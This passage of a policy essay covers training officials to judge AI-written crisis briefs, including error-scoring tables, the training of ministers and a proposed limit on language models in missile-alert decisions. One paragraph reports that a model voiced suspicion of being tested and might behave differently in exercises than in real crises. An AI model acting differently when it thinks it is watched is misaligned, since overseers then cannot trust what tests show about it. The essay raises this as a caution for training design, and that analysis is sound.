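This step could become a burden if suppliers release updates every few weeks. For crisis work, a ministry could keep one version for a fixed period and retrain officials when it switches to a new one. It would sometimes be using an older, less capable model, but its staff would know that model's faults. Stein also recommends periodic reviews without AI, so that people keep the skills they need to question it. A change of model would be a convenient time for such a review.

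### Scoring 40 briefs

Suppose two officials each judge 40 briefs, of which 32 are sound and 8 contain a seeded error that makes the recommendation wrong.

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound briefs accepted, out of 32 | 30 | 16 |
| Faulty briefs accepted, out of 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Correct decisions, out of 40 | 31 | 23 |

Official A seems much better than B because the total score treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. An official who accepted every brief without reading it would have scored 32. A wrongly rejected 2 sound briefs and accepted 7 faulty ones, while B rejected 16 sound briefs and accepted 1 faulty one. B's record is better if accepting a faulty brief does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. If it does 100 times as much, A's mistakes do 702 units of harm and B's do 116, where one unit is the harm of rejecting one sound brief.

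Real briefs would probably contain fewer errors than those in the exercise. If only 1 in 100 were faulty and both officials behaved as before, B would do less harm only if accepting a faulty brief were at least 58 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. For a brief about travel arrangements, A's habits would be better. When a brief could lead a government to attack a country that was not attacking it, accepting a faulty one is far more than 58 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, which may waste only the time needed to check it.

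That delay can do harm. Rejecting a sound brief that warns of a real attack is a miss, and so is accepting a faulty brief that gives false reassurance. The table above would hide an official's dangerous habit of rejecting every alarming brief and accepting every reassuring one, so instructors should count the two kinds separately.

Official A should practise finding the assumption a brief depends on and tracing it, mostly with briefs whose errors are easy to confirm once someone looks. Official B should practise with sound but surprising briefs and learn quick ways to confirm them. Both would benefit from a third choice, "check first", with a realistic delay before the answer arrives.

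Eight faulty briefs are too few to judge either official with confidence. B's true rate of accepting faulty briefs could be as high as 47%, and the difference between the two officials' sensitivity scores (about 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B) could easily be due to chance.

### Obstacles with senior people

Warning crews train as part of their job, but a foreign minister may have only an hour a year for training. Nobody can order most ministers to take a remedial course or remove them from duty for failing one. Lauren Kahn argues in the Perry World House article on human control that armed forces could lead in using AI responsibly because they control how their people train and work. That advantage applies more to the officers who prepare a minister's advice than to the minister.

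The full programme should therefore go to aides, analysts and duty officers, who are also the people most likely to question the model. The minister should spend the hour on a few briefs with seeded errors and on two questions to ask in any crisis: which claims has somebody traced, and what did the analysts think before they saw the model's answer? A minister who has practised asking for the evidence can partly make up for staff who forget to offer it, as Brzezinski's may have done in 1980. An aide may still be reluctant to tell a minister that a persuasive brief is wrong, so ministers and aides should do at least one exercise together.

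Exercises also leave out much of what makes a crisis difficult. Participants in the trials above were not exhausted or afraid, and no one would die if they made a mistake. They often knew that researchers were studying them. Instructors can add interruptions, conflicting telephone calls and a deadline, but the results will still be better evidence of what officials are able to do than of how they will act in a real crisis.

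The model may also behave differently in an exercise than in a real crisis. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models, and that this made real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that recognises a crisis as fictional might give more cautious advice than it would in a real one, or respond as if it were a game. Officials would then be learning to trust advice that differs from what they would get in an emergency.

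Instructors can avoid part of this problem by writing the briefs in advance, so that the exercise tests only the people. They still need to know how the model behaves, and error rates from artificial tests have the same weakness. The log from step 6 provides an independent check because it contains real questions. If the model's error rate is much higher in the log than in the ministry's tests, officials should rely on the rate from the log.

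### The shortest decisions

In Marsh's model, a president has at most two and a half minutes to think during a submarine attack, and no official could complete steps 2 and 3 in that time. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues took more than ten minutes over each case. An official who can't check advice can only accept or ignore it, and in the meal experiment, people who received wrong advice did far worse than those who received none.

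Stein notes that nuclear safety reviews take months or years, with several layers of checking, written reasoning and no acute time pressure. These conditions give people a chance to catch the model's mistakes, but a missile alert offers almost none of them. Using a language model to write an assessment would also put one more machine between the sensors and the person deciding, and its errors would be much harder to spot than random numbers on a display.

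The case against a ban is that people under pressure make serious mistakes too. On USS Vincennes, software that pointed out the contradiction between the crew's reports and the ship's own data might have saved the airliner. As an example of when a computer should have control, Kahn cites F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the plane more safely then. A ban might also lead a hurried aide to use a model without telling anyone.

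The carrier example supports automating a narrow task that engineers can test repeatedly and whose result everyone sees at once. Judging whether a country is about to attack has none of these features. Comparing two instrument readings is much closer to the carrier task, and software can do it without a language model.

A reasonable rule would bar language models from assessing an attack or recommending a response when officials have too little time to trace the key claim to its source. Ministries can measure how long that takes in exercises. If a trained staff needs six minutes, officials facing a shorter deadline should work from the sensor reports and from options they prepared earlier. They could use a model to help prepare those options, while there is still time to check them. The rule would sometimes deprive an official of good advice, and a ministry should review it as models improve.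 But greater accuracy alone would not justify lifting it, because officials would still be unable to tell whether the model was wrong in a particular case.
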